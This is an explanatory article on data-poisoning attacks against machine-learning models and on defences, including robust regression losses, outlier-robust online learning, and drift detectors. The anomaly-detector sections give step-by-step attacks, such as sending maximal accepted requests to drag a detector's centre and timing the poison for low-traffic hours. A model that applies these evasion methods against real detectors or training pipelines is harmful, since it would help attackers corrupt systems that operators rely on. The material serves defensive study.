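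On the drug data, most of the other defences did worse than removing nothing. The model's errors on the attacker's examples were ordinary in size, so a defence that removed the examples with the largest errors threw out mostly clean data and left the poison with more influence.

TRIM and SEVER both need many examples at once, while an online learner sees them a few at a time. An operator could collect examples in buffers and clean each buffer before the model learns from it. But an attacker could concentrate the poisoned examples in a single buffer, where they would outnumber the clean ones.

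### When the poison doesn't stand out

The small dataset also shows how these defences can make things worse. Suppose the attacker replaces (3, −10) with three copies of (4, 4). Each copy has an error of about 4 at the correct weight, a quarter of the error of (3, −10), but the copies make up 43% of the data. TRIM is given the exact number of poisoned examples, and SEVER removes one example per round for as many rounds as there are poisoned examples. The table gives each method's final weight. The correct weight is 1.99.

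| Method | One copy of (3, −10) | Three copies of (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.76 | 1.38 |
| Huber loss, δ = 1 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Gradient clipping, limit 10 | 1.66 | 1.38 |
| Gradient clipping, limit 4 | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| TRIM | 1.99 | usually 1.02 |
| SEVER | 1.99 | 1.02 |

The three poisoned copies pull the undefended model's weight to 1.38. At that weight, each copy has an error of 1.5, while the clean examples (3, 6.1) and (4, 7.9) have errors of 2.0 and 2.4, so the defences treat the clean examples as outliers. SEVER removes three of the four clean examples, and the Huber loss and the tighter gradient limit reduce the clean examples' influence more than the poison's. TRIM's result depends on its random start. Of the 35 possible starting sets, 22 lead to a weight of 1.02, three to 1.47 and ten to the correct answer.

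*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real data. The four datasets covered loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 examples, and the poisoned share from 0% to 45%. The attacks ranged from those designed only to do damage to those designed mainly to be inconspicuous. The attacker knew the training data and the type of model but not the defence.

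The researchers compared each defended model's error on new data with the error of an undefended model trained on the same poisoned data. The Huber loss did poorly on every dataset except the appliances dataset, whether or not the poison was inconspicuous. TRIM and SEVER mostly worked well when the poisoned share of the data was low and badly when it was high. Even against attacks that aimed only to do damage, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and did harm above that level. Against the most inconspicuous attacks, most defences led to a higher error than using no defence. The results for small neural networks were similar, except on the loan data, where they were worse.

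Inconspicuous poison also did less damage to undefended models. The researchers set TRIM and SEVER to reject 40% of the examples regardless of how many were poisoned, because they were testing poisoned shares of up to 45%. When little of the data was poisoned, these defences were bound to discard many clean examples, which probably explains part of the harm. It can't explain the Huber results, since the Huber loss doesn't discard any examples.

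In a separate test on artificial data, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned examples but still began to miss some of them once about 24% of the examples were poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think the poison had moved the model so far that its errors on clean examples were as large as those on poisoned ones.

They propose a defence called BayesClean, which needs no estimate of the poisoned share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, a model that gives each prediction μ together with a standard deviation σ for its uncertainty:

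σ² = noise in the targets + xᵀΣx

The matrix Σ describes how uncertain the model is about its weights. BayesClean accepts examples close to the model's prediction, flags those further away for inspection and rejects the most distant. Poison that doesn't fit the clean data raises the estimated noise, which widens the range BayesClean accepts and makes it less likely to discard large numbers of clean examples.

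BayesClean did about as well as the other defences when little of the data was poisoned and the attack was aggressive. It beat most of them once more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, even against inconspicuous attacks. DUTI, another defence, also did well except on the Boston house-price data, but it needs a small set of examples known to be clean.

The experiments rejected flagged examples too, so they accepted only targets within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, only 38% of clean examples fall in that band. The printed formula also needs checking before use, because it compares |y| with |μ + cσ|, where c sets the width of the band, and so would accept a target far below a positive prediction. The attacks were designed against an undefended model, and an attacker who knew about BayesClean might do better.

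### What k outliers cost an online learner

All of these experiments used finished datasets. For streams, van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, worked out how much harm a given number of outliers can do. They measure harm by regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and the loss of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Their version counts only the clean examples. If S is the set of clean steps, w_t the learner's weights at step t, f_t the loss on that step's example and u any fixed weights, the robust regret is

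R = Σ [f_t(w_t) − f_t(u)], summed over the steps t in S

The algorithm is given k, the maximum number of steps that may be outliers, but not which steps they are. The outliers may be of any size. The algorithm keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far, including the current one, and ignores the current example if its gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest on the list. It passes all other examples to an ordinary online learner.

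Suppose k is 1, so the list has two entries, both zero at the start. Gradients of length 3, 4, 5, 1,000 and 6 arrive in that order. The learner ignores the 3, because the shortest entry is still zero, and accepts the 4 and the 5. When the 1,000 arrives, the list becomes 5 and 1,000, and the learner ignores the new gradient because it is more than twice as long as the shortest entry. It then accepts the 6.

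The list has one more entry than there are outliers, so at least one entry is clean and the shortest can't exceed G, the length of the longest clean gradient. The learner therefore accepts nothing longer than 2G, however extreme the outliers are. The factor of two limits how much clean data the learner ignores. Every ignored gradient also joins the list, so after each k + 1 ignored examples the shortest entry has at least doubled. The lengths of the ignored clean gradients therefore add up to no more than 2G(k + 1), however long the stream is.

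For online gradient descent with a suitable step size, van Erven and colleagues prove that

R ≤ 2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

where T is the number of steps and D the largest distance between any two permitted sets of weights. Without outliers, regret of the order of √T is normal, so the learner can tolerate about √T outliers before they dominate. In a stream of a million examples, that is about a thousand. The table gives the bound divided by the number of steps, as a percentage of DG, which is the most the learner can lose on one clean example compared with the best weights.

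| Outliers in a million examples | Bound on the average regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 40% |

When about 20% of the examples are poisoned, the bound exceeds the largest regret possible on the clean examples, so it is no longer informative. The bound also grows with D, which tends to be large in models with many weights, so it doesn't contradict the result for the artificial task with 10,000 weights.

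No learner can do fundamentally better. Van Erven and colleagues consider a stream in which each example pushes the weight up or down at random. Afterwards, an adversary declares that, among the first k examples, all those that pushed one way were outliers. The learner could not have known which way, so its expected regret is at least DGk/4. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the stream, some of the error therefore remains however much data arrives.

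The operator needs to know k, or at least an upper limit for it, in advance. Setting the step size also requires D, but the operator doesn't need to know the size of the clean gradients. If k is underestimated, the learner can accept outliers. For example, if a gradient of length 900 followed the 6 in the earlier example, the list would contain 900 and 1,000, and the learner would accept the 900 because it is less than twice 900. *LEARN* (2024) aims for low regret when k is unknown.

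Van Erven and colleagues also found a case in which outliers can make up a fixed share of the stream. If the gradients are drawn independently from one distribution and the outliers are the longest 1%, the learner can estimate the cut-off as it goes. Over a million steps, ignoring these outliers adds at most about 2,900 DG to the regret, whereas 10,000 outliers chosen by an adversary add about 40,000 DG to the other bound. For this method, the learner must know the percentage and the length of the stream in advance.

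It can also classify examples by the length of their inputs, in which case an attacker may choose the labels. But that offers little protection against the attack at the start of this section, because an example with a false label counts as clean if its input has an ordinary length. Fitting the false label then counts as good performance under the guarantee.

### Screening examples and combining two learners

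*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) tests two simpler defences for classifiers that learn online. The first skips a new example if the current model gives its label a probability below a threshold β.

The researchers describe this as analysing an example's impact on the classifier, though the test doesn't measure that impact directly. In the logistic regression they used, the test result is closely related to the impact, because an input of a given length moves the model most when the model assigns its label a very low probability.

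They tested it on handwritten digits, with an attacker who controlled 10% of the stream for a time and wanted the model to confuse 6 and 9. Without a defence, the error between these two digits rose from 12% to 25%. The overall error changed less, since the attack involved only two of the ten digits. Screening with β = 0.1 removed the effect and did no harm when there was no attack. However, the attacker did not try to avoid the screen, and the researchers expect screening to force attackers to be subtler and more persistent.

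The other defence combines a fast learner with a slow one. The fast learner follows changes in the data quickly, and the slow one barely reacts to a short burst of poison. If f₁ is the fast learner's prediction and f₂ the slow one's, the system predicts

λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂

and adjusts λ continually to reduce the error on a separate set of validation examples.

Suppose that, in the one-weight model, the fast learner has a learning rate of 0.01 and the slow learner has a rate of 0.0001. Ten copies of the poisoned example (3, 0) move the fast learner's weight from 2 to 0.78 but the slow learner's only to 1.98. The combined weight is 0.88 if the system relies mainly on the fast learner (λ = 0.92) and 1.89 if it shifts to the slow one (λ = 0.08). When the burst ends, clean examples repair the fast learner and λ can rise again. If the ten examples had reflected a real change, the fast learner would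 have been better and λ should have stayed high.

Collinge and colleagues used learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001 and an attacker who controlled 17% of the stream during the attack. λ was at its upper limit of 0.92 before the attack, moved gradually to its lower limit of 0.08 during it, and returned to 0.92 after the fast learner recovered. They report that this shift reduced the attack's effect on the overall error, but show the size of the reduction only in a graph.

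The combination relies on its validation examples to distinguish drift from poison. The experiment used 200 clean ones. If the data later drifts and nobody replaces them, the system will favour the slow learner and resist a genuine change. The researchers suggest using recent training examples instead, which stay up to date but include poisoned ones during an attack. The slow learner also only delays an attack. Halving its weight takes 770 copies of the poisoned example instead of eight, and a patient attacker may be able to send that many.

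### Rare but correct examples

A large error can also mean that the data has changed and the model needs to learn from it. Suppose the true weight suddenly changes from 2 to 5, and every new example is (3, 15). The current model predicts 6, so its error is 9. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary learner gets halfway to the new weight in eight examples. With gradient clipping at 10 it takes 15, and with the Huber loss and δ = 1 it takes 50. An attacker using the same examples to move the weight from 2 to 5 would need just as many in each case.

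Limiting how far one example can move the model only slows learning, but filtering out examples the model fits badly can stop it. A learner that skipped every example with an error above 5 would keep its weight at 2 indefinitely. For the same reason, Collinge and colleagues warn that a high screening threshold makes it harder for the model to follow drift.

Limiting the influence of large errors can make a model underweight rare examples even when the data distribution is stable. Suppose an insurer's model predicts a single number for all customers, and in a year 95% of them claim nothing and 5% claim 100. With the squared error, the model learns the correct average of 5. With the Huber loss and δ = 1, each large claim moves the model no more than an error of 1 would, so the model learns about 0.05. It would underestimate the insurer's costs by 99%, although every example was genuine. Increasing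 δ to 10 raises the prediction only to about 0.5.

Removing unusual examples sometimes helps, because real datasets contain mistakes. On the house price data, one of the models that Jagielski and colleagues trained with TRIM had an error 6.42% lower than the same model trained on unpoisoned data. On the drug data, when the attacker's share was small, all the methods that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested did better than the model trained without added poison, apparently because they removed a few natural outliers. But both studies measured the average error over all test examples, which could fall even if the error rose for a rare group, such as patients who need an unusually high dose. An operator would have to measure the error on such groups separately to detect this.

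## An anomaly detector that learns from the traffic it judges

The input filters tested earlier measured distances from class centres that the operator had calculated once, from clean data. Network traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, so a fixed filter gradually starts to flag ordinary requests. Many operators therefore let an anomaly detector keep learning. Nobody labels the new data, so the detector's own test determines which points it learns from, and an attacker can exploit that.

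Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can push one of the simplest such detectors. It keeps the average c of past data and flags any new point x that lies further from c than a radius r:

‖x − c‖ > r

The detector uses points that pass this test to update the average and ignores the rest. Engineers have used versions of this method to detect network intrusions and to monitor wireless sensors and jet engines.

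The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov argue that operators usually tune it by hand after looking at the alarms, and that updating it automatically would let attackers poison it too. But the limits still move with the average, because they are always one radius from it.

### How points that pass the test move the average

Suppose a detector checks the size of requests to a web server. The average is 500 bytes and the radius is 100, so the detector accepts anything from 400 to 600 bytes. An attacker wants to send a malicious request of 900 bytes. The detector would accept it only if the average were at least 800, so the attacker has to raise the average by at least 300 bytes, or three radii.

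The attacker sends a harmless request of exactly 600 bytes, which passes. This slightly raises the average, and with it the upper limit. The next request can then be slightly larger, and the attacker always sends the largest one the detector will accept. A fixed cap, like those in KX's library, would stop this attack at 600 bytes.

The speed of the attack depends on how the detector treats old data. One common rule replaces a fixed fraction 1/n of the average with each new point:

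c_new = c + (x − c)/n

The influence of old points fades, so the detector behaves roughly as if it remembered the last n points. An accepted point lies at most r from c, so it can move the average by at most r/n. The attacker achieves this maximum every time by sending x = c + r. After i points, the average has therefore moved

i/n radii

Kloft and Laskov prove this result. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs 3,000 requests to move the average from 500 to 800.

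If the detector keeps its entire history, each new point counts for less than the one before. The detector starts with n clean points, so the attacker's first point has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on. Each moves the average by its weight times r. The total shift in radii is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The bound holds because 1/k is less than the area under the curve 1/x between k − 1 and k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move the average by D radii. Kloft and Laskov give the same formula and credit the original result to a 2006 paper by Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph.

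| Shift needed | Points needed with a fading memory | Points needed with full history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 0.1n | 0.11n |
| 1 radius | n | 1.7n |
| 3 radii | 3n | 19n |
| 5 radii | 5n | 147n |

Full history gives strong protection against large shifts but almost none against small ones.

Both calculations assume that the attacker controls the whole stream and knows the current average. Kloft and Laskov consider the second assumption realistic because anyone who can watch the traffic to the same server can estimate what the detector has learned.

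A detector can also store n actual points and drop one whenever a new one arrives. If it drops a point at random, the expected shift is again i/n. If it drops the oldest, the attack is faster, because the attacker's early points replace clean ones that are now far behind the average. A shift of three radii then takes only about 1.7n points, by the same kind of calculation.

Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one keeps the remaining points varied, but how well this rule slows an attack depends on the number of inputs. Kloft and Laskov simulated it with 100 stored points and between two and 100 inputs. The attack was about as slow as against full history when there were two inputs, but faster than against the fading memory when there were 100. Points with many dimensions tend to be far apart, so even the nearest stored point can be far behind the attacker's.

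### What a long memory costs under drift

Kloft and Laskov suggest a larger n as a compromise. It slows the attacker, but it slows the detector's response to drift just as much. Any accepted point, clean or malicious, can move the average by at most r/n, so the detector can follow genuine change by at most one radius per n points, the same speed at which an attacker with full control can drag it.

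For example, if a server receives 10,000 requests a day and n = 1,000, the average can move by up to ten radii a day. An attacker who supplies all the traffic needs about seven hours to shift it by three radii. With n = 1,000,000, the same shift would take at least 300 days, but the detector would also take months to adapt to a new version of the website.

The detector adapts even more slowly if it keeps its full history. Suppose it has run for a year when the typical clean request grows from 500 to 550 bytes, with all new requests still inside the radius. The new data will have as much weight as the old after another year, so the detector takes a year to close half of the gap and nine years to close 90%. With a fading memory of 1,000 points, it closes half of the gap after 693 requests, or less than two hours.

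The detector cannot adapt to a sudden jump in request size, whatever its memory length. If clean requests move to between 700 and 800 bytes, it rejects all of them until an operator resets it.

### An attacker who controls part of the traffic

In practice, clean requests keep arriving during an attack and pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov use ν for the poisoned share, which earlier sections called ε. They first assume that the detector accepts every clean point and starts at the clean points' average, which stays constant.

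Let D be the current shift in radii, with a fading memory. A poisoned point arrives with probability ν and moves the average forward by 1/n radii. A clean point arrives with probability 1 − ν and on average moves it back by D/n. The expected change per point is

(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n

The clean points pull harder the further the average has moved, until the two pressures balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected shift approaches this value but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. Solving for the expected shift after i points gives the formula in the paper:

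ν/(1 − ν) × [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i]

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore expect to shift the average by at most 0.11 radii, or from 500 to 511 bytes. Moving it by three radii would take 75% of the traffic. The memory length n affects how quickly the attacker approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. A larger n also reduces the random variation around the expected shift. Kloft and Laskov simulated 500,000 points with a poisoned share of 5%, and the average followed the formula closely.

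An attack fails if the malicious point lies further outside the original radius than this limit. (A sentence in the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the calculations use the correct version.)

The assumption that the detector accepts every clean point fails once the average has moved far enough. If clean requests are spread evenly between 450 and 550 bytes, the detector accepts all of them until its average passes 550. It then starts to reject the smallest requests, which would lower the average the most. Once the average passes 650, it rejects every clean request and learns only from the attacker's requests.

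The clean requests in this example pull the average back hardest when it is at 550 bytes, half a radius from its starting point. An attacker who can overcome that pull can keep moving the average indefinitely. To do so, the attacker's share of the traffic, ν, must be greater than (1 − ν)/2, which means more than a third. With a 40% share, the formula predicts that the average will stop at 567 bytes, but it continues past that point and eventually reaches 800.

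### Stopping when clean points are rejected

As a further safeguard, Kloft and Laskov propose measuring the false positive rate during operation and stopping the detector's learning if the rate exceeds a limit α. In their mathematical model, the detector also rolls back to a safe earlier state.

In the example with 40% poisoned traffic, a 0.5% limit on the share of clean requests rejected stops the attack when the average reaches 550.5 bytes. Without the limit, the attacker would raise the average to 800 bytes.

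For the general case, Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected shift is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The false positive limit α appears twice in the bound because rejecting clean points helps the attacker in two ways: fewer clean points remain to pull the average back, and the rejected ones may be those that would have pulled it back most. With α = 0, the bound is the same as before. When 5% of the points are poisoned, the bound is 0.053 radii for α = 0, 0.058 for α = 0.5% and 0.063 for α = 1%, so tolerating a few false positives reduces security only slightly.

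The proof assumes that clean data is symmetric along the direction of the attack and does not drift. Genuine drift also raises the false positive rate, so the safeguard can stop the detector from learning when it needs to adapt.

The operator also has to know which flagged points are clean. An attacker can send junk that triggers alarms, and if the operator counts those alarms as false positives, learning stops even though the detector has rejected no clean points. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough to estimate the false positive rate.

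### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They collected 145,069 requests, averaging 489 bytes, and drew a random sample of 2,950 for their experiments. The malicious requests came from 20 exploits, inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. All 20 were in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security.

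The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, out of almost 17 million possible sequences. Its radius was set to reject 0.1% of clean requests.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all the traffic, and the detector stored 250 points, dropping the one nearest to each new arrival. The attacker got all 20 exploits accepted after sending between five and 88 poisoned requests, the equivalent of replacing 2% to 35% of the stored points. The average moved about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts, partly because every poisoned request had to be a valid sequence of bytes.

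The attacks needed so few requests because the exploits lay only slightly outside the radius. For a detector trained on 1,000 clean requests, they were 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond it. Keeping all the history would barely help over distances this short, because the attacker would need only about 10% more requests for the most distant exploit and fewer extra requests for the others.

The researchers then calculated the poisoned share each exploit would require. If an exploit lies D radii outside the limit, the attacker needs at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic. This gave 5.5% for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the most distant. Simulated attacks on a detector with a fading memory agreed:

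| Exploit | Shift needed | Predicted share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin (nearest) | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (most distant) | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site, but it would be cheap on a small one. The ratio of poisoned to clean requests must be at least D, so if a site receives 10,000 clean requests a day, the attacker needs to send 580 to 1,790 poisoned requests, which one computer can easily do.

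The attacker can also wait for an hour when traffic is low. With n = 1,000, about 200 poisoned requests mixed with 200 clean ones would shift the average by 0.18 radii, enough for any of the 20 exploits. A limit on the attacker's share of traffic therefore has to hold over every period about as long as the detector's memory.

To find a practical false positive limit, the researchers also measured the highest false positive rate during 10,000 steps of attack with various shares of poisoned traffic. They concluded that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. Such a limit prevents the average from moving arbitrarily far, but it may not prevent shifts as small as those the exploits required.

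### Replacing the average with a robust statistic

Outliers move the median far less than the average (see the section on floors and caps), so the detector could centre its limits on the median of a window of recent requests. The table shows where the centre settles in the example with clean requests between 450 and 550 bytes, assuming the window is long enough to make chance variation negligible.

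| Poisoned share | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 511 | 506 |
| 20% | 525 | 513 |
| 30% | 543 | 521 |
| 40% | no limit | 533 |
| 60% | no limit | no limit |

The attacker now needs more than half of the traffic to pull the centre far away, compared with a third before. But a smaller share can still move the median, and a shift of 13 bytes may be enough to let the malicious request through if it lies just outside the limit.

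In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied poisoning of a more complex network detector and rebuilt it using robust statistics. The original detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which traffic varies most. The detector treats variation in these directions as normal and flags traffic that departs from them. An attacker who adds enough variation in another direction during training can make that direction look normal too, so that later attacks along it go undetected.

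An invented example with two network links shows how a robust measure can help. Traffic on links A and B is independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 2. If PCA keeps one direction as normal, it keeps link A, and the detector flags unusual traffic on link B. The attacker then adds 40 units of traffic to link B in a tenth of the measurement intervals. This raises link B's standard deviation to about 12, so PCA now treats link B as normal instead.

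If the detector measures variation by the MAD instead of the standard deviation, the added traffic raises link B's MAD only from 1.3 to 1.5, still well below link A's 6.7. The detector still treats link A as the normal direction and flags attacks on link B. An attacker could defeat it by adding bursts of widely varying size in more than half of the intervals, but that would take far more traffic.

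### A detector trained across many machines

Robust statistics work in these examples because there are many clean measurements of each quantity. The Finnish security company F-Secure tested robust statistics in a system without many clean measurements, as part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of artificial intelligence and data analysis. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) describe the results in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*.

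The system looks for suspicious program launches. According to Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, Microsoft Word often starts other programs and other programs often start the Windows command prompt, but Word rarely starts the command prompt. When it does, the cause is often a malicious email attachment. Apart from small correction terms, the system scores a launch of program B by program A as

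share of launches in which A starts B / (share in which A starts anything × share in which anything starts B)

Suppose that in a million program launches, Word does the launching 1% of the time and the command prompt is the program launched 2% of the time. If the two were unrelated, Word would launch the command prompt about 200 times. If it does so only once, the score is 1/200, or 0.005. A low score means that two common programs form a rare pair.

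Each machine counts its own launches and regularly sends the counts to a server, which adds them up to form a global model. The system sorts scores into ten categories by percentile. Category 1 covers the most ordinary 90% of launches, category 2 the next 9%, category 3 the next 0.9%, and so on. The thresholds between categories move whenever the server updates the model.

Marchal and colleagues considered an attacker who controls some of the machines and wants a suspicious launch to look ordinary. The attacker can do this in three ways:

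- Report a very high count for the pair in question, which raises its score.
- Report negative counts, to make one of the two programs look rarer than it is. This also raises the score.
- Report many other rare launches, which lowers the thresholds.

The last method leaves the target's score almost unchanged. For example, if 50 of a million launches score lower than the target, the target is in the lowest 0.005% and belongs to category 5. If the attacker adds 9,950 launches that also score lower than the target, the target is in the lowest 1% and moves to category 3.

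The server can block the negative counts by discarding any report that contains one, since no program can start another fewer than zero times. This is one of the few cases in which a lower limit stops an attack completely, because no genuine value can fall below it.

To counter the other two attacks, the researchers tried replacing the simple sum of the reports with more robust methods. One used the median count for each pair. Another, the trimmed mean, discarded the highest 10%, 30% or 50% of the positive counts for each pair. A third scaled every machine's counts to the same total, so that all machines had equal influence, and also trimmed the highest 10%.

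The test of these methods used reports from 3,149 machines and five target pairs that began in categories 5 to 7. The table shows how many of the five reached category 1 or 2 when the attacker inflated their counts. The last column shows how much, on average, each method changed the categories of common pairs when there was no attack.

| Method | One attacking machine | Five machines | Ten machines | Average change without an attack |
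|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Equal totals, trimmed 10% | 4 | 5 | not tested | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 5 | 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Trimmed mean, 30% | 2 | 5 | not tested | 0.96 |
| Trimmed mean, 50% | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.92 |

The median and the 50% trimmed mean stopped a single attacking machine, but ten out of 3,149 defeated both. Each target pair appeared in the reports of at most five clean machines, so the ten attacking machines outnumbered them. A median over all 3,149 machines would not solve this, because it would be zero for almost every pair. No method fully prevented the attack on the thresholds. With nearly every method, the target pairs fell to category 4 or 5, much as they did with the sum.

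The robust methods also distorted the model even without an attack. The median moved common pairs by almost one category on average, and in the worst cases a robust method moved a pair by five categories, the kind of change an attacker would want. Marchal and colleagues concluded that robust aggregation is unsuitable when machines differ greatly and most pairs are rare.

### Checking each machine's report as a whole

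Discarding suspicious reports before adding them up worked better. The researchers first tried AUROR, an existing method that sorts reports into two groups on each feature and treats the smaller group as suspicious. They discarded a report if it fell into the smaller group on at least four of 18 features.

AUROR caught 66% to 100% of poisoned reports when each one carried a whole attack. When the attacker spread an attack over 50 machines, it sometimes caught only seven or eight of the 50 reports. It also flagged 568 of one day's 3,149 reports when there was no attack, partly because it always splits reports into two groups, even if they are all clean. Marchal and colleagues also give AUROR a false positive rate of 0.3% over a week that included that day. The two figures conflict, because a 0.3% rate would mean only about 56 flags in the entire week.

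Their own method, EE-detection, learns what clean reports look like and rejects reports that differ too much from them. For each category from 2 to 10, it calculates the share of a machine's launches in that category and the share that comes from the category's most frequent pair. It uses the first share to detect attackers who add many rare launches and the second to detect those who inflate a single pair. The method then fits an ellipse-shaped boundary, called an elliptic envelope, around the clean reports and discards any report outside it.

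EE-detection caught every poisoned report that carried a whole attack, whether the attacker inflated a count or targeted the thresholds. When the attacker spread the inflated counts over up to 50 machines, EE-detection missed at most one report. Without an attack, it changed the categories of common pairs by only 0.14 on average.

The false positive rate depends on how strict the boundary is, which the operator sets by choosing what share of the training reports to treat as possible outliers. The rate was 6.1% with the share set to 5%, as it was against inflated counts, and 0.1% with the share set to 0.1%, as it was against attacks on the thresholds. In an earlier, smaller test, the looser boundary detected 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned reports, which suggests that it also catches most attacks.

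F-Secure then ran EE-detection with the looser boundary for three months in 2020, on more than 40,000 reports a day. The detector discarded between 0.05% and 0.2% of them, and this share did not rise over time, although the company never retrained it. The researchers examined 20 machines it had flagged repeatedly. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare but harmless software, and six had newly installed or updated software. One was malfunctioning, one was probably being used to analyse malware, and two were undergoing security tests. They found nothing unusual on the last one.

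The researchers argue that leaving out some of these reports improves the global model, because it should not learn that malware tests are normal. But servers and machines with rare software are legitimate, and the model may raise more false alarms on them if it never learns from their reports. The researchers suggest explicit exceptions or separate models for these machines.

Retraining the detector only occasionally also gives attackers fewer chances to shift its decision boundary. However, its features depend on the category thresholds of the global model, which changes every day. An attacker who moved those thresholds slowly could affect the detector's measurements without tampering with its training data. The simulated attacks covered only one daily update and were not designed to evade EE-detection, so they don't show how it would perform against an attacker who spread the attack over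 weeks.

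## Monitoring training data and model updates in production

F-Secure's server checked each machine's report before adding it to the model. Companies that retrain models every day or every hour similarly check whole batches of data. Software compares each batch with what the engineers expect, and an engineer looks into whatever doesn't match. Most of these checks are meant to catch bugs, such as a column that has suddenly gone empty, but poisoned data goes through them too.

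Google's data-validation system is a good example of monitoring training data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from a faster or more accurate algorithm, so engineers should look after the data as carefully as the algorithm. The system is now available as the open-source library TensorFlow Data Validation. The newest version listed on piwheels' *tensorflow-data-validation* page dates from June 2025. Google also uses the library's method of comparing distributions in its cloud monitoring services.

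### How the library checks a batch

The guide published by TensorFlow describes these steps:

1. The library calculates statistics for every column, such as how often it has a value and how the values are distributed.
2. From the first dataset, it drafts a schema, a description of what correct data looks like. The schema states which columns must be present, what type of value each one holds, how many values each example should have and which values are permitted. An engineer reviews and corrects the draft.
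3. The library compares the statistics of each new batch with the schema.
4. It compares the distribution of values in the new batch with an earlier batch.
5. It returns a list of anomalies, each with the name of the column and a short explanation.

In the guide's example, the schema requires every record to have exactly one value in the column for how a customer paid. An engineer can relax this so that only half of the records need a value. The schema lists the permitted values for such a column, and for a numeric column it can set a range, like the floor and cap in KX's library. TensorFlow's library drafts the schema cautiously to avoid fitting it too closely to one dataset, as KX's default limits did. The schema can also cover the labels, which KX's check apparently ignores.

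In the guide, a new batch contains the payment type "Prcard", which is not on the list. The alert shows the value and its frequency, which is less than 1% of examples. If the value is legitimate, the engineer adds it to the list; if it is an error, the engineer should fix the data before training. The check doesn't delete anything, so the company has to decide whether an anomaly should stop the update or only send a message. If an engineer approves a strange value without investigating, the check will accept it from then on, even when it comes from an attacker.

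The library can also check examples one at a time and group those with the same anomaly. An operator could then filter out the bad examples and keep the rest of the batch.

### Comparing the values in two batches

A batch can satisfy the schema and still differ from the day before. Suppose the payment types on two days are as follows:

| Payment type | Monday | Tuesday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
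| Card | 55% | 51% | 4 points |
| Cash | 42% | 46% | 4 points |
| Other | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

For columns like this, the library uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any one row. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of value i in the two batches, the distance is

d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance here is 0.04, which is above the guide's threshold of 0.01, so the library would raise an alert. The guide's sample alert shows a distance of 0.0435984 and lists "Cash" as the value that changed most.

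The right threshold depends partly on batch size. If each day has 10,000 examples and 42% of customers normally pay in cash, the difference in cash share between two days has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points from chance alone. With a threshold of 0.01, or one percentage point, the cash share would set off an alert on about 15% of days even if nothing had changed. With a million examples a day, these false alerts would almost never happen.

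For numeric columns, the library sorts the values into ranges and calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, the divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no values. For the payment data it would be only 0.0012, so a threshold that suits one measure can be far too loose for the other. Google Cloud's *Monitor features* still gives 0.3 as the default threshold for both.

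### What a comparison lets through

It is possible to calculate how much poison a threshold allows. If the attacker supplies a share ε of the batch, and the clean data has the same distribution as before, the new share of value i is

qᵢ = (1 − ε)pᵢ + εrᵢ

where rᵢ is its share in the poisoned examples. The difference is therefore ε(rᵢ − pᵢ), which can never be larger than ε. With a threshold of 0.3, an attacker who supplies less than 30% of the batch can't set off this alarm, whatever values they send. If all the poisoned examples say "Cash", the attacker needs more than 52% of the batch to trigger it. With a threshold of 0.01, the limit is 1.7%.

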